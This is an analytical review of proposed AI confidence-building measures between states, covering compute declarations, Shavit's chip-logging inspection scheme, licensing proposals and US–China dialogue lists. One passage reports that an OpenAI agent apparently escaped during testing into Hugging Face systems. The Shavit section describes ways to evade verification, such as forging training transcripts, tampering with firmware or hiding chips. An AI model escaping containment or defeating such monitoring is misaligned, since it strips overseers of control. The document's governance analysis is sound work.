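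Arms-export law hinders joint red-teaming. The U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control the export of items on a munitions list, including dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. They also control some information about those items, so a company might break the law by sending a foreign partner a sufficiently detailed set of weapons questions. Shoker and colleagues report that many labs avoid the problem by red-teaming only with information that the government does not control. The most dangerous material may therefore get the least joint testing.

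Refusals also work only for dangers already identified. If a future model discovered a new toxic compound, that compound would not be in anyone's dataset. Shoker and colleagues see this as a reason to start sharing early, while the datasets can consist of public but hard-to-find information. Sharing may become riskier if models play a bigger role in biochemical discovery.

### Four categories and no constraints

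Shoker and colleagues sort these measures into four categories. They keep three from the UN repository, which are communication and coordination, observation and verification, and cooperation and integration, and add transparency. They drop both "training and education" and "military constraints". Dropping the first makes little difference, since they say table-top exercises could fall under it.

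Leaving out constraints matters more. The repository in UNODA's *Military CBMs* has more than 25 entries in that category. Shoker and colleagues don't directly explain why they omitted it, but they give a general reason to doubt that states would accept limits. They say states are reluctant to join security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities, and even less likely to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Their example is a French defence ethics committee, which advised continuing research on autonomous weapons partly because an enemy might use them.

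This is a good reason to expect limits without verification to fail, but a weaker reason to leave limits out altogether, since verification could provide some of the missing guarantee, as inspections did at Stockholm in 1986. The argument also applies mainly to limits on what states develop. Most governments would give up little by pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, as Horowitz and Scharre had pointed out, but the workshop list does not include such a pledge.

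In 2024, Shoker and colleagues wrote that confidence-building measures are either "additive", where states adopt new practices, or "restrictive", where they limit their behaviour or capabilities. The tools they then recommended, red-teaming and evaluations, were both additive.

### Verification without a measure

The proceedings' section on transparency does include two paragraphs under the heading "Observation and Verification". In the first, Shoker and colleagues say that parties can agree to use empirical methods to check whether others are complying with an agreement, although states will not usually reveal everything about their military capabilities. They cite the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and write that all of them include third-party verification. The Biological Weapons Convention is a doubtful example, since Horowitz cited it in 2021 as a treaty with no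 verification regime. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory.

Verification often depends on technology that can detect what one is looking for, and software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Shoker and colleagues write that efforts to detect misuse of AI had therefore concentrated on hardware. Their example is U.S. export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking materials, aimed mostly at Russia and China. They note that export controls are not necessarily CBMs.

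They then argue that hardware controls will probably not be enough to prevent misuse. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. People can adapt an existing model with less computing power than its original training required, rent access to one over the internet, or download an open one. Keeping chips from a country also does not change how it uses the technology it already has. They do not recommend any measure in this passage.

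These are strong arguments against relying on export controls, but they don't settle whether countries should declare or inspect their hardware. Export controls try to stop a rival from getting chips, whereas a rival that made a declaration would keep its chips and tell others how many it had. It could still be useful for governments to know roughly how much computing power the other side is using to train new models, even if some people can misuse downloaded ones. The point about algorithms applies better to declarations, since a count of chips becomes a poorer guide to a country's AI as developers learn to do more with each chip. Shoker and colleagues do not discuss declarations, which is surprising given how promising Wehsener, Reddie and Walker had found compute for verification six months earlier.

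Monitoring comes up again in the conclusion, which discusses who might run the measures. Suggestions ranged from new offices within existing government agencies to international institutions that would oversee compliance and distribute benefits to participating states and labs. Two of the workshop's breakout groups independently compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Shoker and colleagues call the comparison "oft-used and potentially problematic" but do not say what the problem might be.

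The participants also proposed incentives for states to accept monitoring. States that followed the rules could first use shared facilities for testing AI models. Later they would gain access to data, and to subsidies to help their young companies use the facilities. As Shoker and colleagues acknowledge, this would tempt a country with little data much more than the United States or China, which already have plenty. Those two countries' participation would matter most. The participants described the rewards in some detail but did not say whether monitors would look at chips, training runs, test results or something else.

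Shoker and colleagues doubted that states would agree to this soon. They write that countries behind in military or technological strength may believe CBMs will put them at a further disadvantage, and that this belief may make a commitment to more intrusive monitoring "politically intractable in the near-term". This tentative judgment about what governments would accept does not imply that verification would be useless or technically impossible.

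### Scores for the 2023 list

| Measure | Score | Basis in Shoker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Proposed | Links between rival governments for crises |
| Incident sharing | Proposed | Database of security incidents caused by foundation models |
| Transparency documents | Proposed | Model and system cards; published policies and procedures |
| Evaluation sharing | Proposed | Shared refusal datasets and common benchmarks |
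| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Proposed | Both, among companies and among states |
| Provenance | Proposed | Cryptographic records and watermarks |
| Limits on use | Absent | None |
| Compute declarations | Absent | Hardware appears only in connection with export controls |
| Training limits | Absent | None |
| Verification or inspection | Mentioned | Treaty examples, comparison with the nuclear agency, rewards for accepting monitoring |

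The score for verification is the most debatable. Shoker and colleagues recommend joint red-teaming partly because outsiders can't otherwise check system cards, and they write that provenance methods could help states verify whether others' AI systems follow agreed restrictions. A generous reader could score both as verification proposals, but each already counts in its own row, and Shoker and colleagues don't explain in either case how a state would check an uncooperative rival.

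## Compute declarations and training limits as proposed in 2023

The workshop's participants left open how a state could check on a rival that did not want to cooperate. In March 2023, five months before their list came out, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published a detailed answer for one activity, the training of very large AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how inspectors could use records that the chips keep to find out whether a developer had broken an agreed rule. Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind announced a year earlier.

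Shavit suggests that reports on large training runs could serve as a "confidence-building measure" and cites Horowitz's 2021 work, though the paper is not itself a list of such measures. So at least one researcher had connected compute declarations with the earlier lists well before 2024.

### From chips to training runs

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It can be estimated as the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach, times the length of the run in seconds. That fraction, called utilization, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

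Shavit gives the speed of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, as 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations per second. At 40% utilization, a developer with 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations over a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds).

A training limit is a ceiling on this total. If governments agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would still be well below it after 90 days. There are two ways to reach it, which are to train for longer or to use more chips:

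| H100 chips, at 40% utilization | Length of run | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10²⁶ |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10²⁶ |

A compute declaration can cover chips, data centers or training runs. A declared number of chips is mainly useful as an upper bound on how much computation a developer can do in a given time. For example, 10,000 H100s would need 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations even if every chip ran at full speed, which no developer achieves. A rival that believed the declaration would know that the developer could not exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a month.

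A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same 10,000 chips could train one model with 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, train ten models with a tenth as many operations each, or answer customers' questions and train nothing. The count also means little without the type of chip, since newer chips are much faster. Even when the type is known, the speed is open to some dispute, because an H100 works about twice as fast when the developer accepts less precise numbers.

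The count also becomes a poorer guide as algorithms improve, and it does not include chips that the government has hidden or that its companies rent abroad.

### How an inspector would check a run

Shavit's design is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks the rules. The rules could be one country's laws or an agreement between several countries. Consumer devices would be exempt, and developers would keep their models, data and settings confidential.

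The checking starts inside the chips, which hold a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in memory during training. Each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights on that chip. The chip can store the snapshot as a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. Anyone with the same weights can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so the chip holds evidence of what it was training without revealing the model.

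The developer has to keep a transcript of each training run that is detailed enough to show where the weights in the snapshots came from. The transcript includes the training data, the settings, and copies of the weights at regular points in the run (checkpoints). The developer gives the inspector a hash of the transcript, so that the inspector can detect any later change to the transcript.

The inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. For each snapshot in the logs, the developer must provide a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only short segments. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains the model on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the segments match, the inspector can accept the transcript and use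 it to calculate how many operations the run took. A snapshot that fits no transcript is a sign of an undeclared run.

Inspectors could find a large hidden run by checking a small number of chips. If a country has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them to exceed the limit, each chip picked at random has a one-in-ten chance of having taken part. The chance that none of 29 inspected chips took part is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. If the same run were hidden among a million chips, about 300 checks would give the same confidence. But if the hidden run used only ten of the 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of all the chips. Random inspection therefore suits limits on very large runs but is a poor way to police small ones. These calculations assume that every chip in the run logged at least one usable snapshot.

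None of this would help if the developer had chips that the inspectors didn't know about. Shavit therefore adds a directory of chip owners, which would record each AI chip's first buyer and any later ones, starting from the factory. Inspectors could visit an owner and ask to see the listed chips. A directory is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The directory would be a compute declaration, and the inspections would give other countries a reason to believe it.

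### Assumptions and gaps

Shavit presents the design as a set of narrow technical problems, some of them unsolved. One is a new variant of "proof of learning", the problem of proving that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. A dishonest developer could try to invent a believable transcript for a model it had trained another way, and spot checks would have to catch this. Honest re-runs also rarely match the original exactly, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors must therefore allow for small differences, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

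The design also assumes that owners cannot tamper with the firmware. That may be reasonable for a company overseen by its own government, but it is a much bigger assumption for a government, which can have a national laboratory tamper with its chips. A country that makes its own AI chips could leave out the logging unless foreign inspectors had access to its factories. The directory would also have no record of who bought chips sold before the scheme began.

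The re-runs would also need a computing cluster that both the developer and the foreign government trusted. The developer would not want its training data on the government's machines, and the government would have little reason to trust the developer's. Such a cluster is hard to arrange between countries that need verification because they distrust each other.

Even a perfect version of the design would cover only training, so it would not reveal that somebody had stolen a finished model or adapted a downloaded one on a handful of chips. The workshop raised the same objection to relying on hardware controls. Inspectors would learn about a violation only after at least part of the training had taken place. Researchers worked on several of these gaps in 2025 and 2026, but in 2023 the design was a research agenda, and no government could have implemented it in 2024.

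Governments could have made compute declarations in 2023 by exchanging chip counts, without special firmware, just as the Helsinki states announced their military maneuvers without inspections. As with those announcements, nobody could have checked the declarations properly.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, the same month as the workshop list, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system of international rules that relied partly on counting compute. Robert Trager also co-wrote the workshop list, which had 23 authors.

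A 2023 paper proposed that states create an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country had written the agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where the US regulator can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of International Civil Aviation Organization standards.

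Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to take part. Members could refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country AI chips. Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. This would make punishment the default, whereas under most international agreements, punishing a violator takes political effort that each country would rather leave to the others. However, if one large market left, others might follow.

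The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. They would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the training procedure, the data and the hardware.
- AI companies that use more than a certain amount of compute would need one for the company itself, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules.
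- Data centers with more than, for example, 1,000 high-end chips would need one too. They would have to account for every such chip they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and turn away customers without a licence.

The two example figures are consistent. A data center with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and a smaller one would take longer. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take under three days. Trager and colleagues cite Shavit on checking that a project ran on the hardware its developer had named.

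A developer with a licence can use more than 10²⁴ operations, so licensing becomes a training limit only if regulators refuse licences for training runs above some size. Countries would need much the same things for a licence or a limit: a way to count operations, a record of who has the chips, and a regulator with the power to forbid a training run.

As an optional measure, the organization could track where AI chips are and who owns them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to track nuclear material. This is the element closest to a compute declaration between states. Trager and colleagues recommend that states explore a registry of AI hardware in which every chip has its own identification number.

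### Who would do the inspecting

National regulators would oversee the leading AI companies, and the international organization would assess the regulators. Smaller countries without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor their companies. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement mainly to protect secrets, because foreign inspectors in a leading laboratory would probably learn how to build what they were inspecting.

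This makes the proposal easier for the United States and China to accept, but gives them less assurance about each other. The Chinese government would have to rely on the organization's opinion of American regulators, who would be the only officials to see inside American companies. A dissatisfied state could assess other countries itself, as the US aviation regulator does. That works in aviation partly because countries want to keep their access to American airports.

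Their reasons for not copying the IAEA may explain why Shoker and colleagues called that comparison potentially problematic. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most frontier AI development. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, whose process is highly political. The council's permanent members all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in regulating AI partly diverge.

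Algorithmic secrets are harder to deal with. An organization that sets a threshold of 10²⁴ operations needs to know what developers can do with that much compute, and this changes as their methods improve. But a developer that had just found a method ten times as efficient would not want an international body to learn of it. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores, without seeing the algorithm. A rival government that received both a compute declaration and evaluation results could do the same, so the two measures together may reveal more than a developer would like, even if each looks harmless separately.

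As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither figure is strong evidence. Aircraft would have become safer without the ICAO, though perhaps more slowly, and they themselves say the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

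The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer and thought civilian rules could be a testing ground for them. That may be the right order, but a government that feared a rival's army would learn little from the scheme about that army's chips. The hardware registry might help somewhat if it covered chips before anyone decided how to use them.

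### The American reporting order

In 2023, the United States introduced compute declarations that companies made to their own government. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on October 30, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing certain powerful foundation models or intended to. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

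Until the department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The 10,000 chips in the example would pass that in about seven hours. The order also applied to a computing cluster if it was in a single data center, had fast internal connections, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

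That last figure corresponds to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000-chip cluster, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, was a tenth of the reporting threshold for clusters. Even the 32,000 chips that could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would have fallen below that threshold, though the developer would have had to report the training run. Trager and colleagues gave example thresholds that were a hundred times lower for both models and data centers.

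A threshold for single data centers also gives developers a reason to spread their chips over several sites. Trager and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that regulators consider the distance between chips and the speed of their connections. The problem has grown since, because newer training methods need far less communication between machines. With these methods, developers could, at least in theory, train a model across distant sites over ordinary connections.

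The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not limit their size. The same threshold could instead be used to require a licence or to cap training. Reporting is the least demanding of the three for developers, and the reports will be useful to a government that later wants one of the stricter measures.

The reports were designed to inform the US government rather than to reassure other countries. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, and in September proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly, each covering the past three months and plans for the next six. The department promised to keep the information confidential. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The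 department wanted to know, among other things, whether "action is necessary to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models" so that arms manufacturers and other defence suppliers could use them.

Another part of the order required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This, too, would have given the United States information about other countries' use of compute, but it was closer to intelligence gathering than to confidence-building, because those countries' governments would have had no say in it and received nothing in return.

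Domestic reports can still be a step towards international ones, because a government cannot tell a rival how much compute its companies have unless it knows. The American reports ended too soon for anyone to try this. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still described the quarterly rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from refugees to offshore drilling, and included no reason specific to compute reporting.

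## Lists for the United Nations and for US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

UNIDIR published the next list in July 2024, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas 2024), the last paper in its project on the subject. The list covers AI in international security generally, not only weapons, and is meant for talks among all UN members, including those that develop no advanced AI. It does not mention compute, although Biden's order had already made compute a matter of government policy.

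Puscas offers ten suggestions for discussion, which do not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position. States could write national AI strategies, agree on safety terms and standards, explain how they review the legality of AI weapons, and hold regular talks between their militaries. They could fund civilian safety research, agree on principles or limits for particular uses of AI, and adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They could also share best practices for testing, work against misuse and proliferation, and set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI.

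### What delegates thought of the UN list

UNIDIR discussed the suggestions with delegates from every UN regional group at a closed workshop in late May 2024. The delegates scored each suggestion from 1 to 4, once for how politically acceptable it would be and once for how much good it would do. Six suggestions had two versions, which they scored separately. These are the averages for eight of the sixteen versions:

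| Suggestion | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
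| Start a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The suggestion on high-risk uses, which includes promises to keep AI out of certain areas, got the highest impact score of all sixteen. Puscas thinks it may have scored lower for acceptability because states would have to sign a politically binding document. The military talks deal with similar dangers but commit states only to talking, and they scored well on both scales. The delegates apparently thought limits would work but be harder to agree on.

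A low score may mean that a government wanted something stronger. Puscas points out that states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons may think a voluntary code of conduct would undermine their position.

The delegates were also wary of new institutions and of disclosure. Small delegations may not have the staff for another round of meetings, and some states may fear duplicating existing talks. Among the measures on legal reviews, paying to train reviewers scored 3.3 for acceptability, and publishing one's own procedures scored 3.0. Puscas takes this as a sign that states may not want to share information about how they work. If so, they would presumably be even more reluctant to list their data centers than to describe a legal procedure.

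All the averages fall between 2.5 and 3.7 and come from a selected group of states, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. More importantly, the delegates never scored verification, compute declarations or training limits because UNIDIR had not put them on the list, so the survey is not evidence that states reject them.

### Limits and declarations in the UN paper

Puscas divides earlier CBMs into actions to take (transparency and cooperation) and actions to avoid (constraints), with no separate heading for verification. States have agreed on constraints less often in worldwide forums than in bilateral and regional ones, where they often tied the constraints to advance notice, as at Stockholm. A list written for the whole UN is therefore unlikely to include a limit on training.

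Some of the paper's examples of transparency closely resemble a compute declaration. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange data on their research centers and laboratories, and declare their vaccine factories. A UN expert group on outer space recommended visits to launch sites and exchanges of information about major military spending on space. Declaring data centers would be similar, but Puscas does not suggest it.

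Few states submit the biological declarations consistently, partly because some lack trained staff but mainly because many are unwilling. A government may report no major changes although its biotechnology industry has advanced significantly, or make mistakes because its agencies didn't coordinate. Even an honest mistake can reduce trust if other countries notice that the declaration contradicts public information. The same could happen with declarations about chips, especially where private companies own most of them and the government has no reliable count.

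Puscas mentions incident reporting only as an example of a safety measure that states could start with and later expand. Another suggestion, made at the workshop, was to have some way to signal that an AI system had behaved unexpectedly. Neither this nor incident reporting is among the paper's ten suggestions.

### Looking for common ground in documents

Each side in US–China talks could learn something useful from the other, a difficulty that a UN list largely avoids. *Topics for Track IIs*, published by the think tank IAPS in May 2024, names two dangers of unofficial talks about advanced AI. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, or reveal more than they meant to about what their own country can do.

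In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which the two countries' documents already agree. They published this policy paper in January and a research version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, in May. They compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and rated the overlap on each risk and each approach to governance as strong, moderate or weak.

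The two countries had a good deal in common on the reliability of AI systems but little on "input controls", which are rules about what goes into building AI, such as data and computing power. Siddiqui and colleagues also set aside topics too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. Chips would have had trouble meeting either criterion, since American export controls were already among the main disputes between the two governments.

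They made four recommendations, each for a different group:

- The two governments should discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep these capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
- Industry groups should include Chinese companies in their work, particularly on content provenance, or set up separate talks with them.
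- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer approaches to safety and governance.

Siddiqui and colleagues mention compute only in their list of subjects for unofficial talks, which includes compute thresholds and the registration of models. A threshold like the one in Biden's order could decide which developers have to report their training runs, so discussing one would be a step towards compute declarations. But Siddiqui and colleagues did not recommend that either government make such declarations.

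Comparing documents is a sensible way to find topics that neither side will refuse to discuss, but a weaker guide to what they would agree on, because they may use the same words differently. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, gives the example of Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase could mean protecting the people who use AI, or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

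Documents also go out of date. The comparison included only 14 American documents, and one of them was Biden's order, which Trump revoked on the day the policy paper came out. Because the order was so broad, losing it matters in a set that small.

### Brookings and the case for a short list

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, two years after the only earlier round, in Geneva. Several authors then wrote lists for the new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution in Washington, wanted a few narrow risks that both sides could treat as technical problems. They suggest three:

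- models that help people carry out cyberattacks
- models that make it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliable models whose mistakes, such as defective code, could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure

Technical experts from both governments would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release, including by red-teaming, and ways to reduce the risks, such as keeping a model inside a safe environment. Each side would receive regular updates and might also promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

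MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the United States and China should not negotiate over safety measures. They take up the "parallel" action recommended by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which neither government adopts a measure only because the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it, because each already thought the policy was a good idea.

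This approach needs little verification, because neither side relies on the other to keep a promise. But it can't help much where caution would put a country at a disadvantage. A government that would delay a powerful model only if its rival did the same would gain little from hearing about the rival's best practices.

MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious proposals for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wanted the governments to define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and restrictions on releasing models might become possible once the talks have restored a minimum of trust. Other authors dispute that order and want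 verification first.

They also keep three subjects off the agenda. The first is pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, which China would see as an attempt to hold back its industry. The second is giving Chinese institutions access to the strongest American models, which would be politically impossible in Washington. The third is export controls, which have their own forums. Supporters of tighter controls can still support safety talks if the two remain separate.

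A compute declaration would not break the rule against negotiating, because a government could publish how many chips it has without asking for anything in return. But it would be hard to separate from export controls. The US could use an honest count of China's chips to judge how well the controls were working, and China has little reason to help with that. This may be one reason MacCarthy and Schonander leave compute out, though they do not discuss it.

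Kimmel, a former American diplomat, similarly suggests that Beijing may see a deal involving compute declarations and a pause in training as a hidden way to contain China's rise. Kimmel compares this with China's approach to nuclear weapons, where it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for the talks, some of which came from *Promising Topics*. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or unofficial dialogues. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The other six experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

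When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. These results give some support to the Brookings list. But the groups were very small, Kimmel found most participants through professional contacts, and the views of seven former American officials are not a good guide to what Beijing would accept.

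### Who would do the testing

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026), a briefing on the coming US–China talks, is mainly concerned that even a short list needs people who can carry it out. It argues that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often have no authority, while the officials with authority lack the technical knowledge.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the US government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models, but it cannot stop a release and tests companies' models only under voluntary agreements. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, though some of its members do. According to the roadmap, an endorsement from the two presidents without suitable institutions below them would produce "a channel rather than a process".

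The roadmap predicts that a layered arrangement will emerge over one or two years, in which expert bodies exchange evaluations and diplomats and security officials oversee them. Narrow confidence-building measures would begin with risks both sides already recognize, mainly cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The talks would cover AI that improves itself or escapes human control only in the most optimistic case.

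Starting with cyberattacks may be harder than this suggests. The roadmap itself calls the subject particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the copying of American models. It says biological and nuclear dangers may be easier because neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties.

Sharing evaluations has its own difficulties. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily take as a demand for American technology. American testing is also becoming more secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carry out the order. The United States may therefore have less to share at a time when more authors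 are recommending it.

### A Chinese list that starts with non-state actors

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a Chinese view of what the dialogue should cover. Xiao looks for measures in each of three groups of risks from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society.

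Xiao starts with misuse because it offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Terrorists and criminal groups threaten both countries, and experts have already discussed many of the technical questions in unofficial dialogues. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their provenance and watermarking systems compatible, and cooperate against deepfakes and fraud.

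The negative lists limit how AI is used, a kind of measure the Brookings authors leave for later. Xiao's version is voluntary and concerns what people do with AI, so both countries could still develop whatever models they like. Watermarks that work across borders would also be useful, because a Chinese platform could recognize the mark on an American-made image, although criminals could still remove it.

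For malfunctions, Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. It could work on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification. Scientists would also need places to meet, online or in third countries, without endangering their future travel or exchanges. The third group of risks includes harm to children and job losses. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive area, and so the easiest place to show goodwill.

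Like Horowitz and Scharre, Xiao wants crisis channels because a government could mistake another country's AI failure for an attack. Xiao also cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, an American AI company. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it.

Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and develop a fuller crisis system later. The reason is the gap between knowledge and authority that Asia Society also describes. A hotline between leaders would be of limited use if the people who understood an AI failure worked for a company and had no link to the hotline.

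Even if the two sides agreed on points of contact, those contacts would need to know what to report. At a discussion that China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides start by talking about a few incidents, partly from public information, before negotiating what each must disclose. This would postpone the problem of defining an incident, which the 2023 workshop could not solve, but it would leave each government free to keep quiet about its worst failures.

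Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and criticizes both governments. The United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. China asks for technical talks but has not published a clear agenda, which lets the United States shape much of the discussion. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting and stop framing every AI development as part of their rivalry.

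This is Xiao's main disagreement with the Brookings paper, which argues that safety talks can go ahead whatever happens to export controls. Xiao's view has some historical support. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several unrelated dialogues, including one on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. But a pause in restrictions before each meeting would give Beijing a reason to ask for frequent meetings, so American officials may see it as a concession.

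Xiao does not propose compute declarations, training limits or inspections, and does not explain their omission. Xiao's complaint about export controls suggests that China would be suspicious of a request to count its chips.

Some American authors would start with armed forces instead of non-state actors. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend talks mainly on military AI. They consider commercial AI a poor subject because the Trump administration does not want to burden American companies. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable topic because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Either starting point leaves most large training runs off the agenda, because private companies carry them out.

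### Scores for the three lists

| Measure | Puscas (2024) | Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) | MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Mentioned: Cold War examples | Absent | Mentioned: urgent contact between meetings, but no standing channel |
| Incident sharing | Mentioned: example of a safety measure | Absent | Proposed: notice of urgent developments |
| Transparency documents | Proposed: national strategies, legal reviews | Mentioned: transparency as a shared concern | Absent |
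| Evaluation sharing | Proposed: best practices for testing | Proposed: tests for dangerous capabilities, common standards | Proposed: testing protocols |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Proposed: table-top exercises in future talks | Mentioned: standards for adversarial testing | Mentioned: exchange of red-teaming methods |
| Provenance | Absent | Proposed: talks between companies | Absent |
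| Limits on use | Proposed: no AI in some high-risk uses | Mentioned: the 2024 nuclear statement | Mentioned: the 2024 nuclear statement; red lines later |
| Compute declarations | Absent | Mentioned: thresholds and registration in unofficial talks | Absent |
| Training limits | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Verification or inspection | Mentioned: Cold War examples | Absent | Absent |

*Promising Topics* recommends subjects for discussion rather than finished measures. A subject counts as "proposed" if the paper recommends it for governments or companies, and as "mentioned" if the paper leaves it to unofficial talks. Red-teaming is only "mentioned" in two columns because comparing methods differs from testing a model together. The score for incident sharing in the Brookings article is generous, since it rests on a promise introduced with "perhaps".

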